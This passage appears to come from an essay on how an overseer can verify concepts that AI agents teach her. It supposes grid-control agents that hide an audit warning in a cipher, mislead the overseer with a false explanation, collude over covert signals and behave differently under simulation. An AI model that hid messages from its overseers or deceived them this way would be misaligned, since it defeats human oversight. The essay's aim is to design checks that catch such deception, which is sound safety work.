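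Designation helps with one weakness of ordinary safety tests. As Pierucci and colleagues point out, these tests look for behaviour that people can already name, such as deception or self-preservation. Those names may describe what a model does without matching the internal distinctions that produce it. An engineer who watches G-17 doesn't have to decide in advance which human category it belongs to, but she still has to decide what counts as harm, and she'll miss any harm she doesn't think to measure.

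### A teacher with something to hide

So far the machine has had no reason to mislead its students. Suppose the overseer now mistakes the cipher WIIBZ GJXTY DSXTR ROHBD, which encodes "the audit starts Monday", for an alien signal and asks the grid agents to teach her what it means. The agents send it on most Fridays because audits start on most Mondays. They tell her that it marks "slack", a particular way demand falls before a weekend, and show her 20 Fridays on which demand fell this way and the signal appeared.

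The agents' word "slack" refers to a real pattern, and the overseer learns to recognise it. She predicts the next few signals correctly and adds the word to the control-room manual. But she is worse off than before the lesson, because she has stopped looking for a hidden code. Adversarial monitoring would have treated the agents' explanation as a claim to check, but learning a new concept requires some willingness to follow the teacher, which a concealing sender can exploit.

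A teacher can also be wrong without meaning to deceive. One of the words that Hewitt and colleagues trained made Gemma use "like" as often as possible. The description based on Gemma's answers mentioned "like", but it first described a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone". The description closed only 32% of the gap. The solitary tone may have come from the trained word's embedding, which started as a copy of the embedding for "single".

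The overseer therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the agents. The chess study was safer in this respect because Schut and colleagues took the concepts from AlphaZero's internal states and choice of moves instead of asking it to explain itself. The grandmasters could also analyse each suggested move on the board.

#### Predicting unseen cases

The overseer can test a lesson by predicting when the signal will appear in cases she chooses herself. She needs cases that separate slack from audits, because the two usually occur together and she would learn little from more ordinary Fridays. For instance, she might simulate 20 Fridays with slack but no audit, and 20 Wednesdays on which the operators announce a Monday audit while demand is steady. The signal should appear only on the Fridays if it means slack, and only on the Wednesdays if it is a warning about audits.

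If she doesn't think of audits, she should vary as many circumstances as she can, including the day, the season, the staff on duty and the notices that operators send. Agents that recognise a simulation could send the signal to match the lesson, so she should also check records from before the lesson, chosen by her and not by the agents.

#### Changing the message or the sender

Predictions can succeed just because two things happen to occur together, so the overseer should also intervene. She can insert the signal on an ordinary Wednesday and watch how the receiver responds. If the signal means slack, the receiver should turn some generators down. If it starts tidying its maintenance records instead, what she was taught about the signal was false.

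The overseer can also change the sender's internal state. Schut and colleagues tested their method this way, using strategic ideas that chess players already know. When they pushed AlphaZero's internal state in the direction for an idea, it solved more puzzles that depended on that idea, and the more reliable directions helped the most. This is good evidence for the method, although they didn't run this test on the new ideas they taught. In the grid, the overseer could strengthen whatever the agents say represents slack and check whether the signal becomes more frequent.

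Plug-in evaluation works for messages too. The overseer can replace the signal with a plain statement that demand is falling before the weekend and check whether the receiver behaves the same way. She should look at more than one kind of behaviour, because a false description can do well on a single score. Hewitt and colleagues trained one word on answers from a model told to give factually wrong or fatally flawed responses. The description based on Gemma's answers called for random words, strings of characters and unfinished sentences. It closed 127% of the gap, more than the trained word did. But the score measured only how wrong the answers were, and a random string is as wrong as a confident false statement, so the score couldn't show which the word stood for.

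#### Asking an independent model

The overseer can give another model the grid's raw records, but not the agents' lesson, and ask it to explain the signal. If the model also proposes slack, she has somewhat more reason to believe the agents. If it proposes audits instead, she knows what to test next.

This agreement is stronger evidence when the second model is more independent of the first. Gemma and Gemini both gave shorter answers when someone asked for "a lack answer", although few people would read the phrase that way. Two models from one company may share other odd associations, and both may accept the same false explanation. Suppose each model misses 20% of false lessons. Both will miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but if they always make the same mistakes, both will miss 20% and the second model adds nothing. The overseer should therefore prefer a model from another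 developer that learned from different data and has no contact with the agents. She can also invent some false lessons and count how many the model detects.

Agents can use a word to conceal a message even when an engineer has correctly learned the concept it stands for. KQZEM might mark a real pattern in the meter readings and pass every test, while the agents occasionally also send it without the pattern to warn each other of an audit. If they do this once for every 100 genuine uses, an engineer who has learned the concept will still interpret KQZEM correctly about 99% of the time. But she can also now recognise when KQZEM appears without the pattern, and she should examine those messages for a hidden meaning.
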